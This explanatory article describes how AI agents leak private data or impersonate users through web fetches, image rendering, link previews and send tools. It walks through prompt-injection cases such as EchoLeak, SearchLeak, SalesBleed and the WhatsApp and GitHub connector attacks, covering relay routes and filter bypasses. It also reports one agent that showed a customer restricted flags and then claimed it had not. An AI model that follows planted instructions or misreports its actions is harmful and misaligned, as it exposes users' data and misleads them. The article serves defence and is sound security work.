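# Data leaks and impersonation through the web and messaging tools of AI agents

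## What does it mean for an AI agent's tools to leak data?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, usually over several steps. A tool is a function that the model can call, for example to fetch a web page, search a mailbox or send an email. Agents work as browsers, coding assistants and office helpers, and much of their usefulness comes from access to their users' private data. A leak occurs when some of that data reaches a person with no right to it. Security engineers call such a transfer exfiltration. They use the term egress for all traffic that leaves a system, including web requests and messages. Even without a leak, an outsider can cause harm by getting the agent to send messages of the outsider's choosing to the user's friends or colleagues from the user's own account.

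### The agent loop

A language model only produces text and "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *How tool use works*. To use a tool, it writes a structured request, which ordinary software around the model carries out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes the rest of the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software appends the tool's result to the text the model started from, then queries the model again with the longer text. The model either requests another tool or writes a message to the user, which ends the turn. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

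The model's context is all the text it is working from at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the conversation, any files and the tool results so far. In Codex, the context grows with each turn until the software condenses it to save space. A web page that the agent read early in a conversation can therefore still be in the context when the agent opens the user's files much later.

The user sees little of this. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built a test agent at eBay, put private data in its context and asked it to summarise web pages that contained planted instructions. Over 480 runs, the agent sent data out about 89% of the time, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The model was small and the private data was in plain view, so the 89% is a poor guide to commercial agents. The missed detections have a more general cause, since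 an agent can send a request partway through its task without changing the summary that the user reads at the end.

### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model reads as content but follows as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* points out that the outsider is neither the user nor the AI. The trick resembles a phishing email aimed at the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them.

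David C described a flaw in this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Suppose a recruiter's software uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV asking for approval. The candidate's data has become an instruction, just as in the database attack. A database programmer can prevent this by having the software send the contents of the form separately from the command, so that the database never interprets them as a command. But a model has no separate place for the CV. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text before it, and by then the instructions and the CV have been, in Willison's phrase, "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

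Developers use markers to show which text came from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to obey the user and treat tool output as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined whether a model's internal activity reflects these markers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, on identical passages wrapped in different markers, so that it could learn only the effect of the marker. When they then relabelled user messages from real conversations as tool output, the probe still registered them as user speech, at 76% to 88% across four models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the success rate was 2% when the planted command registered least as user speech and 70% when it registered most.

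This evidence suggests that a model judges who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, which an outsider can control. The probes covered only four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the mechanism in the largest commercial systems can only be inferred. Ye and colleagues also conclude that models which resist injection have mostly learned to recognise familiar attacks. That would explain why models with near-perfect test scores still fail when attackers keep rephrasing their prompts.

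Training does help against prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the known attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but that the most effective ones now resemble ordinary social engineering, with a plausible story in place of a blunt command. Filtering out such a story is much the same problem as detecting a lie. A dangerous page can also reach the model without the user choosing it, because some assistants load a preview of any link in the conversation, which adds the page's title and description to the context. In December 2025, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

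### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

When a model follows a stranger's instructions, the damage depends on what the agent can access and where it can send information. Willison identified three conditions that together leave an agent open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. His name for the combination, the "lethal trifecta", is now widely used.

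Suppose an assistant can read its user's mail and fetch any web address, and the user asks it to summarise a page of soup recipes. Somebody has planted a request on the page, meant for assistants, for the date of the reader's next dentist appointment. When the assistant loads the page, this request enters its context along with the recipes. If the model mistakes it for a request from its user, it searches the mailbox, finds the appointment and fetches an address on the page owner's site with the date written into it. Requesting an address also sends that address to the site, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, so the page owner now has the date, and the user still gets a good summary of the recipes.

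Take away any one condition and the theft fails:

- Without the mailbox, the assistant may still obey the planted line, but it has no appointment to find.
- If the assistant reads only text from people the user trusts, the line never reaches it. That restriction has to cover the mail as well, since anyone can send an email.
- If the software loads only the page that the user named, and the model has no other means of sending anything, the date gets no further than the user's own screen.

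Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same reasoning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it changes things and communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. The agent's job determines which property to give up. OpenAI's engineers use a shorter version, in which an attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

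A single tool can meet all three conditions, so counting tools is a poor way to check for them. A mailbox holds private messages, accepts messages from strangers and sends replies. A tool that fetches web pages meets two of the conditions, because it brings in untrusted text and sends requests out. Users also combine tools from different suppliers, and no single supplier sees the combination. By June 2025, Willison had listed 17 reports of such weaknesses in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others, going back to April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This leaves the model as easy to mislead as before, so the fix works only while that route stays blocked.

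### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that someone misleads into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates programmers' code for the machine, had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

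No check failed. The compiler, in Hardy's words, "serves two masters": it held some authority from the company and some from the user, and could not specify which it was using. Hardy also noted that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission.

An agent can leak data in the same way. In the soup example, the user has authorised the assistant to load web pages, search the mailbox and fetch addresses. A permission system that checks those calls one at a time will approve each of them, because each is routine. The problem is the sequence, in which a stranger's text prompted the search and the result went to the stranger. As with the compiler, this can happen without any faulty code. A page-summarising tool that was harmless for a year can leak private mail once somebody connects the mailbox.

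Hardy proposed that a program present, with each action, a specific grant of authority for that action, which he called a capability. The compiler would then write debugging output only where the user was allowed to write. This is harder to apply to agents. Lan and colleagues argue that older programs were confused about which master they were serving, while agents are confused about what their master meant, because the request to read a page and the instructions inside the page arrive in the same form. David C goes further, calling language models "inherently confusable" and saying that designers can reduce this risk but never remove it. He recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X, which is that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email would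 then have only the powers that its user would give the stranger.

### Two harms

Meta illustrates its rule with an imaginary Email-Bot that reads, summarises and answers a user's mail. An instruction planted in a spam email could make the bot forward private messages to the attacker. It could also make the bot send the user's friends phishing messages, which try to trick people into handing over passwords or money.

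In the forwarding case, the harm comes from what the message contains and who receives it, and the sender's name doesn't matter. In the phishing case, the message may contain nothing private, and it goes to people the user already writes to. The attacker does harm by using the user's name and the trust recipients place in it.

In November 2025, Willison acknowledged in the blog series *Prompt injection* (2025) that the three conditions describe only data theft. Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it also counts an agent's power to change things, but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked untrusted input plus that power as "safe" if the agent had no private data. That combination can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule's "sensitive systems" include any system that matters to the user's security, and Meta changed the label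 to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, an email account that sends in the user's name is a sensitive system even if the agent cannot read any of its messages. To impersonate a user, then, an attacker needs only a way to get text in front of an agent that can send from the user's account.

Controlling where an agent can send data offers limited protection. A list of approved recipients may stop the agent from sending a user's mail to a stranger's server, but it will let through a fraudulent message to the user's sister, whose address is on the list. A message can also both impersonate the user and leak data, if it gives a contact private information about somebody else.

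### Leaks without an attacker

Agents also leak data when nobody is trying to make them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea gave three unnamed models 12 routine office and personal tasks, with no planted instructions. Depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute running them, 15% to 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe. The agents usually protected obvious secrets such as passwords, but did worse when the right answer depended on the audience. One agent noted that it must not show a customer the internal risk flags on the customer's account, showed them anyway, and then reported that it had not. In a few runs of a staff onboarding task, agents guessed an email address instead of looking it up, and wrote to addresses at slightly wrong company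 domains.

Models could do the job well and still be unsafe. In Singapore's runs, when a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded supplier details, two of the three models met every criterion for correctness but fewer than half of the criteria for safety.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested oversharing by cooperative agents on a larger scale, with 15 agents and 117 scenarios. In one example, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes the personal shopping next to it. Other scenarios involve vague requests that could lead an agent to send everything it has, or content that is suitable for one recipient but not another. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98%, though both completed most of the tasks. The researchers had searched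 for scenarios likely to cause leaks, so these figures are useful for comparing agents, but not for estimating how often leaks happen in daily use.

Success should be measured differently for mistakes and attacks. In Goel and Gurevych's study, three light interventions cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points among runs in which the agent attempted the task. For accidents, that is a large gain, since fewer accidents mean less harm. But an attacker can keep trying until something works, which is why Willison says that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security.

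An accidental leak requires private data and a way to send it out, but no untrusted content, and Meta says its rule does not cover agents' mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted text can still send the shopping list to the wrong person. Limiting where an agent can send data would stop an email to a guessed domain, whatever caused it, but not the shopping list, because the colleague was a permitted recipient.

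## How does fetching a web page or an image carry data out?

A web server sends a page only after it receives a request, and the sender writes part of that request, so it can carry data out. In the soup example, the assistant gave away the dentist appointment just by requesting a page. Images work the same way, and much ordinary software requests them automatically.

### What a request reveals

Suppose someone searches a library's online catalogue for books by Virginia Woolf. The browser requests an address with three main parts. The host name, "catalogue.library.example", identifies the computer to contact. The path, "/search", specifies a page or function on that computer. The query, "author=woolf", supplies the details the library needs to run the search.

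The library's server receives the full path and query, along with the time, the sender's network address and usually the name of the program that made the request. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI points out, so a thief who owns a website can collect data from an agent by reading the log, without any special software. The address doesn't have to lead to a real page, since the server can log a request and still return an error. Encryption hides the path and the query from eavesdroppers along the way, but not from the thief, who receives the request.

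Before sending the request, the browser looks up the host name's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. If no nearby server has the answer stored, the lookup goes to a name server that the domain's owner runs or rents, and the owner can log it. The lookup reveals the host name but not the path or the query, so it carries far less data than a full request. But because the lookup happens first, a firewall that blocks the web request may already have let it through.

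A server can also respond with a redirect, a second address that most programs then request automatically. Shortened links work this way. OpenAI warns that redirects weaken any check that covers only the first address, because a link can start at a reputable site and end at an attacker's. A relay has a similar effect, but the first site fetches the second address itself and passes back the result. Because the browser contacts only the first site, a rule limiting where the browser may connect won't block the request if it allows that site.

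Searching for odd-looking addresses is an unreliable way to find stolen data, because many legitimate addresses look odd too. Some chart services draw a diagram from text that the requester puts in the address, according to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, an unsigned post on a security blog. Links to files in cloud storage contain long strings of random-looking characters. Stolen data can also be short and readable, such as a six-digit login code.

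### Which program makes the request

The obvious way for data to leave is through the agent's own fetch tool. The model supplies an address, and software on the vendor's servers requests it. The vendor can inspect each address before the request goes out, but this only works if the inspection covers every request. According to trackr.live, the inspection covered only the first request in Reprompt, a flaw in the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Copilot's later requests could send out the user's location, profile details and parts of earlier conversations.

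The user's browser can also make the request, even if the model doesn't call a tool. Chatbots usually write their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation to mark headings, links and pictures. Markdown represents a picture by its address, and the browser requests the picture from that address when it displays the answer. This request comes from the user's computer, so it doesn't pass through any filter on the vendor's servers. The chatbot's website can restrict such requests with a content security policy, which lists where the browser may load pictures and other material from.

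Chat programs such as Slack, Discord and Telegram load the page behind a link to show a preview with its title and a picture. Loading the page sends a request to whoever runs it. The request often comes from the chat company's servers, where neither the agent's vendor nor the user's employer can control it.

Email programs can load images when someone opens a message, and marketers have long used invisible images to learn who reads their mail. An assistant built into an email program displays its answers inside that same program. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, names Outlook and Teams as programs where an image in Copilot's answer would load automatically.

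So the same answer can be safe in one program and leak data in another. In a window that shows only plain text, no request goes to an address until somebody clicks on it. But if the user pastes the answer into a ticketing system that makes link previews, that system requests the address without a click.

### Why the answer looks harmless

The text of the answer can be entirely correct, as in the soup example, and the image can be too small to notice. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, April 2023) describes an attack by Roman Samoilenko that used a single-pixel image to take data from a ChatGPT conversation. A website added the planted text to whatever a visitor copied from the page, and the visitor then pasted it into the chat. If the attacker's server returns no image, the user sees a broken image, which is common enough on the web.

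In a demonstration against Microsoft's Bing Chat, text planted in a web page took effect at once, but the image that carried the data out appeared only a couple of exchanges later. By then, a user would have little reason to connect the image with the page.

### Pictures in ChatGPT and Bing Chat

The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace the Red, found the same weakness in ChatGPT a few days after Samoilenko and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. ChatGPT had just gained plugins, add-ons that could fetch web pages or the transcripts of videos. *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023) describes how whoever controlled a page that a plugin fetched could make ChatGPT summarise the conversation and put the summary in the address of a picture. When ChatGPT displayed the picture, the summary went to the attacker. Nothing checked where the picture came from. OpenAI replied that displaying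 pictures in this way was a feature and that it planned no changes.

Rehberger had reported the problem in Bing Chat to Microsoft a day earlier. Bing Chat could discuss the page open in the user's browser, and one comment or advertisement on that page was enough to steal anything else on it, along with a summary of the conversation. Microsoft treated this as a vulnerability. On 15 June it notified Rehberger of a fix, according to Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat* (2023), and the earlier attacks stopped working. At least part of the fix was a content security policy that let the browser load pictures only from a few of Bing's own domains. (Looking back in 2026, Rehberger dates the fix to May.)

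OpenAI did not release its first fix until December 2023. The day before the release, Rehberger could still receive a consenting user's conversation in a live demonstration. With the fix, the ChatGPT web page checked with an OpenAI service that an address was safe before loading a picture from it. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023) described the fix as helpful but incomplete, because it still allowed some pictures from arbitrary sites, which could leak small amounts of data. Each version of ChatGPT also had to run the check itself, and the iPhone app did not, so it was as exposed as before.

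Anyone who inspects a page can see its content security policy, and the browser enforces the policy for everything on that page. But OpenAI didn't publish the criteria for its check, so outsiders could only guess at them by trying addresses. Rehberger kept finding ways around the check, as well as places where OpenAI hadn't applied it, until OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025. The check now depends on whether OpenAI's web crawler has already seen the exact address in public. In Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (2026), Rehberger calls the newer version a significant improvement that still lets small amounts of data through.

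### Link previews in Slack and Telegram

*The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) relays a warning from Rehberger about link previews in Slack, which Slack calls "unfurling". If a chatbot in a Slack channel can read private data and a stranger's text misleads it, it may post a link with some of that data in the address. Slack then loads the link to make the preview, which sends the data to the website. No one in the channel has to click, and the chatbot's developer may not have realized that posting a message could contact a website. Slack already let developers turn off previews for links that an app posts, but they had to know that they needed to.

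By 2026, people were talking to agents through messaging apps much more often. OpenClaw, for example, is an agent that users can reach through apps such as Telegram and Slack. PromptArmor, a security company, reported in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* (2026) that under OpenClaw's default settings for the popular pairing with Telegram, a link in the agent's reply produced a preview, which could send out any data the agent had put in the link's address. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the receiving site's log showed a name and an API key, which is a password that programs use. PromptArmor published the OpenClaw setting that turns previews off and reported that this stopped the leak.

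That setting protects only the people who find it. PromptArmor wants chat companies to let developers control previews, ideally channel by channel, and wants agent developers to use those controls. A company testing either product alone could easily miss the leak, because each product works as intended. Telegram has shown link previews for years, and the agent only wrote a reply to its user.

### EchoLeak

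Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's email, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee a single email. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

Copilot's own tools offered few ways to send data out. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Copilot could reach only the organisation's own resources, and Reddy and Gujral add that it couldn't send email by itself. The data left through the window in which the employee read Copilot's answer. Some time after the email arrived, the employee would ask Copilot about something at work. Copilot would retrieve the email along with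 internal documents, follow the email's instructions, and write an answer containing a picture whose address included private data. The employee's browser then sent that data out when it requested the picture.

Microsoft had anticipated much of this, and three of its defences stood in the way:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. It missed an email whose instructions seemed to address the human recipient.
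- A filter removed external links and pictures from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing them.
- A content security policy limited the browser to a list of approved domains, most of them Microsoft's. One approved domain belonged to a Teams service that fetches web content for previews, and this service would fetch from any address.

The browser therefore contacted Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server contacted the attacker. Aim Labs had first found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. Unlike the Teams relay, which required no action from the victim, the SharePoint relay worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

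The flaw exposed everything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents it had retrieved. Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have revealed the email to the user, but the email could include an instruction not to cite it. Copilot was what Hardy called a confused deputy, a program misled into using its authority on someone else's behalf.

EchoLeak became known as the first zero-click attack on a major AI product, meaning one that doesn't require the victim to click on anything. The label is accurate but makes the attack sound slightly easier than it was, because the employee still had to use Copilot and ask a question that brought up the right email. The researchers improved their chances by making the email relevant to many office topics. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025) saw the attack as less novel, calling it an extended variant of attacks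 already known from a dozen products.

Microsoft finished repairing the service in May 2025, and the details became public in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* (2025) reported that Microsoft had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began stripping pictures and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content, and reportedly gave organisations options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's working material in some situations. Excluding those messages can make Copilot less useful, because an outside message may contain the answer to an employee's question.

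### SearchLeak

About a year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot in a closely related way. The attack used the enterprise version's search page, which looks through an employee's mail, calendar and files. The victim had to click one link, which led to a genuine Microsoft address. The query part of that address was meant for search terms, but Copilot also followed instructions written there, so the attacker didn't need a poisoned email or document. The data left through a second address.

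Copilot then searched the mailbox and placed what it found in the address of an image. The demonstration used the subject line of an email, where many services put security codes. The attack could also expose meeting details, salary information and any file the victim could open through Copilot.

Two controls failed. Microsoft converted Copilot's answers to plain text so that the browser wouldn't load any pictures in them, but it did this only once an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the picture before the conversion. The content security policy should still have stopped a request to the attacker's site, but it allowed requests to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which has a search-by-image function that fetches a picture from any address a user supplies. Bing therefore relayed the request to the attacker's site, as another permitted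 Microsoft service did in EchoLeak.

Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), its advisory for CVE-2026-42824, on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published its account. The advisory rates the flaw "critical", the highest severity label, with a score of 6.5 out of 10, and records no exploitation. Microsoft states that it has fully mitigated the problem but doesn't explain how. Varonis recommends cleaning up an answer as it is displayed instead of afterwards, and treating every approved domain that fetches addresses for its users as a possible leak.

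Companies that monitor their networks for leaks could have missed SearchLeak. The first request came from the victim's browser, so a monitor covering only the agent's servers would not have caught it, trackr.live notes. A monitor covering the browser would have recorded a connection to Bing, which is unlikely to look suspicious. Bing then connected to the attacker from Microsoft's network, where the customer could not see the traffic.

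Even after these repairs, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click chains on 3 December 2026 that steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through emails. Cato AI Labs, which discovered EchoLeak under an earlier name, found them.

### SalesBleed

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce platform provides agents that work with those records. Many companies also put a Salesforce form on their public website, where anyone interested in their products can leave contact details. On 24 September 2026, the security company Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, a set of flaws that let an outsider plant instructions through this form. The instructions stayed in the customer database as part of an ordinary-looking enquiry until an employee asked Agentforce to process it. Every later request involving the same record could also trigger them.

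In Zenity's test, the agent looked up company names, deal sizes and email addresses. It could also have retrieved other records the employee was allowed to see. Salesforce's main protection was Trusted URLs, a list of approved domains meant to block links and pictures from anywhere else, but its check misread certain unusual addresses and let them through. Salesforce had already patched a similar leak, ForcedLeak, in 2025, which Ravia described to The Hacker News (2025) as a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce.

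Reports differ on how the data then left. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, attributes it to name lookups. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, describes two other routes, the employee's browser loading a picture and Slack making a link preview. The descriptions are compatible, because loading a picture or a preview normally begins with looking up the host name. If the host name contains the private data, the lookup alone can deliver it, even when something blocks the web request. A company that filters web traffic but not lookups can therefore still leak data.

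Antipov also reports that Agentforce could show the employee a notice that security policy had blocked the content, even though the request had already gone out. An employee who reads this notice will probably conclude that the protection worked, and is less likely to report a problem than one who sees no notice.

Zenity informed Salesforce on 1 June and by 19 August had confirmed that the repaired check no longer let the unusual addresses through (Poireault dates the repair a day earlier). The work lasted until 21 September because SalesBleed also let an outsider post phishing messages in a company's Slack through Agentforce, and Salesforce had to add a confirmation step to fix that. According to 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, the flaws have no CVE number and the published material gives no evidence of real attacks. Security teams that follow new vulnerabilities through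 the CVE catalogue would therefore not have found these.

### Features that nobody had counted as egress

Displaying pictures, previewing links and searching by image all help people read or find things, so engineers listing the ways an agent can send data may well include only email and file uploads. In 2023, OpenAI knew how ChatGPT handled pictures and still classed it as a feature.

By 2025, Microsoft had recognized that images could carry data out and had restricted them, but it had overlooked a Teams preview service on a domain that its own policy approved. In 2026, it had overlooked Bing's image search and the few moments in which the browser displayed an unfinished answer. After each repair, the next overlooked feature was further from the model, in a part of the system whose builders had less reason to think about AI. The Teams and Bing services could relay a request for anyone, which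 did little harm to Copilot's users until a model that read email from strangers could write the address to be requested.

A list of the ways data can leave also goes out of date whenever someone adds a feature. Rehberger still has this worry about OpenAI's improved check. Even if the check is sound, a developer who builds a new way to display images has to know that the check exists.

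## How do message-sending tools carry data out?

In EchoLeak, Copilot could not send email, so the researchers had to get the data out through an image URL. An agent that can send email, post in a chat or write on a website gives attackers an easier route, because it can send them the data directly.

### What a send tool adds

A message-sending tool usually lets the model choose both the text and the recipient. The text can include an entire chat history, and the recipient can be anyone with an email address or a phone number. The attacker can read the message in an ordinary inbox and doesn't need a website. By contrast, when an agent fetches a page, any stolen data has to fit into the URL and goes to whoever runs the site.

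Many send tools also accept attachments, so a file can leave without the model copying out its contents. Agents often reach a messaging service through a connector, a program that offers the service's functions to the agent as tools. Many connectors are MCP servers, meaning they follow a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a WhatsApp connector whose send function accepted any file the user could open, including private login keys. The function also did not check which program was calling it. OSV describes the flaw, fixed in version 0.2.1, as a risk from other programs on the same computer. The missing limit on files would matter just as much if a misled agent called the function.

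The message also travels through a service the user already relies on, such as WhatsApp or Outlook, so the connection looks like normal use in a company's network records, where a request to an unknown website may stand out. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't help either, because it hides a message from everyone except the recipient, and here the recipient is the attacker.

### A diverted WhatsApp message

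In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs connected Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, to WhatsApp and tested it. The company's *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes two experiments.

In the first, the user had also installed a connector that the attacker controlled. Every tool has a written description that enters the model's context and explains when to use the tool. The attacker had put instructions in the description of the connector's tool. When the agent next sent a WhatsApp message for the user, it sent the message to the attacker's number and added the user's chat history. The attack needed only the description and the malicious tool never ran, so isolating the tool from the rest of the computer would have made no difference.

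Two controls failed to stop the attack. The user had approved the malicious connector when its description was harmless. The description changed the next time the connector started, and programs like Cursor did not tell users about such changes. Cursor then asked the user to confirm the WhatsApp message, but the dialog showed a phone number instead of a contact's name and only the harmless beginning of the text. A user who has just asked to send a message expects such a dialog and has little reason to study it.

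The second experiment used no malicious connector. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message. When the agent listed recent chats, the message's text entered its context, and the agent gave away the user's contacts. Invariant Labs found this attack harder to achieve, possibly because models treat a tool's output as less authoritative than its description. It is still more worrying, because the attacker needed only the user's phone number. *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* (Harvey, June 2026) reports a similar finding by SafeBreach Labs, in which an incoming message could make Google's assistant leak data.

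Invariant Labs reported no fix, and it is hard to say who should have made one. Cursor asked for confirmation, the WhatsApp connector then passed on the text it received, and WhatsApp delivered the message from the owner's account.

The same trick can work on email. In another experiment, an agent sent email through a trusted connector, and Invariant Labs used a different connector's tool description to divert all of it.

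### Writing where outsiders can read

An agent can also leak data without addressing anyone, by writing it somewhere the attacker can read. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has many such places. Its repositories, or project folders, can be public or private. In a public repository, anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, and read pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

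Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a leak through GitHub's official connector. The test user had a public repository and several private ones. An outsider planted instructions in an issue on the public repository, and the user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look through the open issues. The agent followed the instructions, read the private repositories and put what it found into a public pull request. This exposed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

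Claude Desktop asks by default before each tool call, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that the GitHub connector alone met all three conditions for data theft.

Invariant Labs found no fault in the connector's code and argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the connector alone. Users want agents to read issues, read private code and open pull requests. The company proposed that the agent's own software limit each session to one repository. That would have stopped this leak, because an agent that had read the public issue could not then have opened the private repositories. It would also prevent any job that requires two repositories.

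In August 2025, GitHub began scanning what agents send to public repositories through its connector for secrets such as passwords and access keys (GitHub, 2025). The connector blocks a call that contains a secret unless the user chooses to go ahead. The scan would probably have missed the text in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move house doesn't have a recognisable format, as access keys often do. GitHub warns that the scan won't stop leaks of other private data.

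In December 2025, GitHub added an optional "lockdown mode" that restricts the incoming text instead. In public repositories, the agent then sees only issues, comments and other items from people with permission to change the code. This would have hidden the planted issue, but it would also hide every bug report from ordinary members of the public, which some people use agents to sort. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, the mode later had a flaw that could make the connector apply one user's stored access rights to another user and so pass outsiders' text to the model.

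An agent that answers support tickets can leak data to an outsider in what looks like an ordinary customer service reply, because the person who files a ticket can usually read the replies. Companies often connect their support mailbox to Jira, a system for tracking work, so that an email from a stranger automatically becomes a ticket. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company Cato in which an outsider filed a ticket with planted instructions, and an agent followed them with the privileges of the employee handling the ticket.

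An agent may leak a shared document without writing anything. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) warns that an agent tidying up folders can move a confidential file to a place that more people can open. An agent can also leak data through calendar invitations, which it can edit and other people receive. A company that checks only outgoing email would miss both kinds of leak.

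### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

Microsoft Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out longer jobs across Microsoft 365, such as preparing reports, sending email and posting in Teams. It works with its user's permissions, so it can read almost anything the user can. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork describes approval as the "primary safety mechanism", meaning that Cowork shows the user a preview and waits for consent before it sends an email or posts a message.

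PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* disclosed an exception in May 2026. When the recipient was the user, Cowork sent the message immediately, and the user could not change this. The exception seems sensible, because a message to oneself gives nobody new information.

But these messages could include pictures from outside websites, so opening a message in Outlook or Teams could send data to the attacker in a picture's address. An address is too short to hold a long document, but it can hold a download link. Cowork can obtain links that let anyone who has them download a file without signing in, so an attacker who received such a link could download the whole file.

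In PromptArmor's test, the user had uploaded a "skill", a file of instructions for a particular kind of task. An attacker had written five of its 81 lines. The user then asked Cowork to review the week's work. The attack succeeded in all five trials and exposed files containing financial and personal data. It also succeeded with Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models that Cowork was using, which searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. The task record showed that Cowork had posted a message but not what the message contained. A user could also schedule the weekly review to run automatically, with nobody watching.

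PromptArmor presented this as a risk in the product's design rather than a single bug. It recommended that administrators block downloads from SharePoint, which stops Cowork from obtaining the download links. The block is a major inconvenience for employees, who can then view the affected files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel. Even with this block, short pieces of text could still leak through an image's URL.

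In June 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* still described Cowork as asking for approval before sending any email or Teams post, and mentioned no exception for messages addressed to the user. Users can also choose "Don't ask again", which Microsoft limits to similar actions in the same conversation. PromptArmor advises companies to forbid that option for actions such as sending email. This is sound advice in general, but it has no effect on messages that Cowork sends without ever asking. Microsoft also plans a control, expected in January 2027, that would keep files and emails classified as sensitive out of Cowork's answers, according to WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

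### Why a safe recipient is not enough

Cowork's exception rested on the assumption that a message is safe if its recipient is safe. PromptArmor's *What is the risk of each Microsoft Copilot?* explains that this assumption fails because "output does not have to be an action to leak data". The program that displays a message may contact an outside server, no matter who the message is for.

Embrace the Red's *Security Advisory* describes the same mistake in a Slack connector that Anthropic published but no longer maintains. Slack's link previews let a misled agent send data to an outside server, even if a company allows the agent to post only in a private channel so that nobody outside sees the posts.

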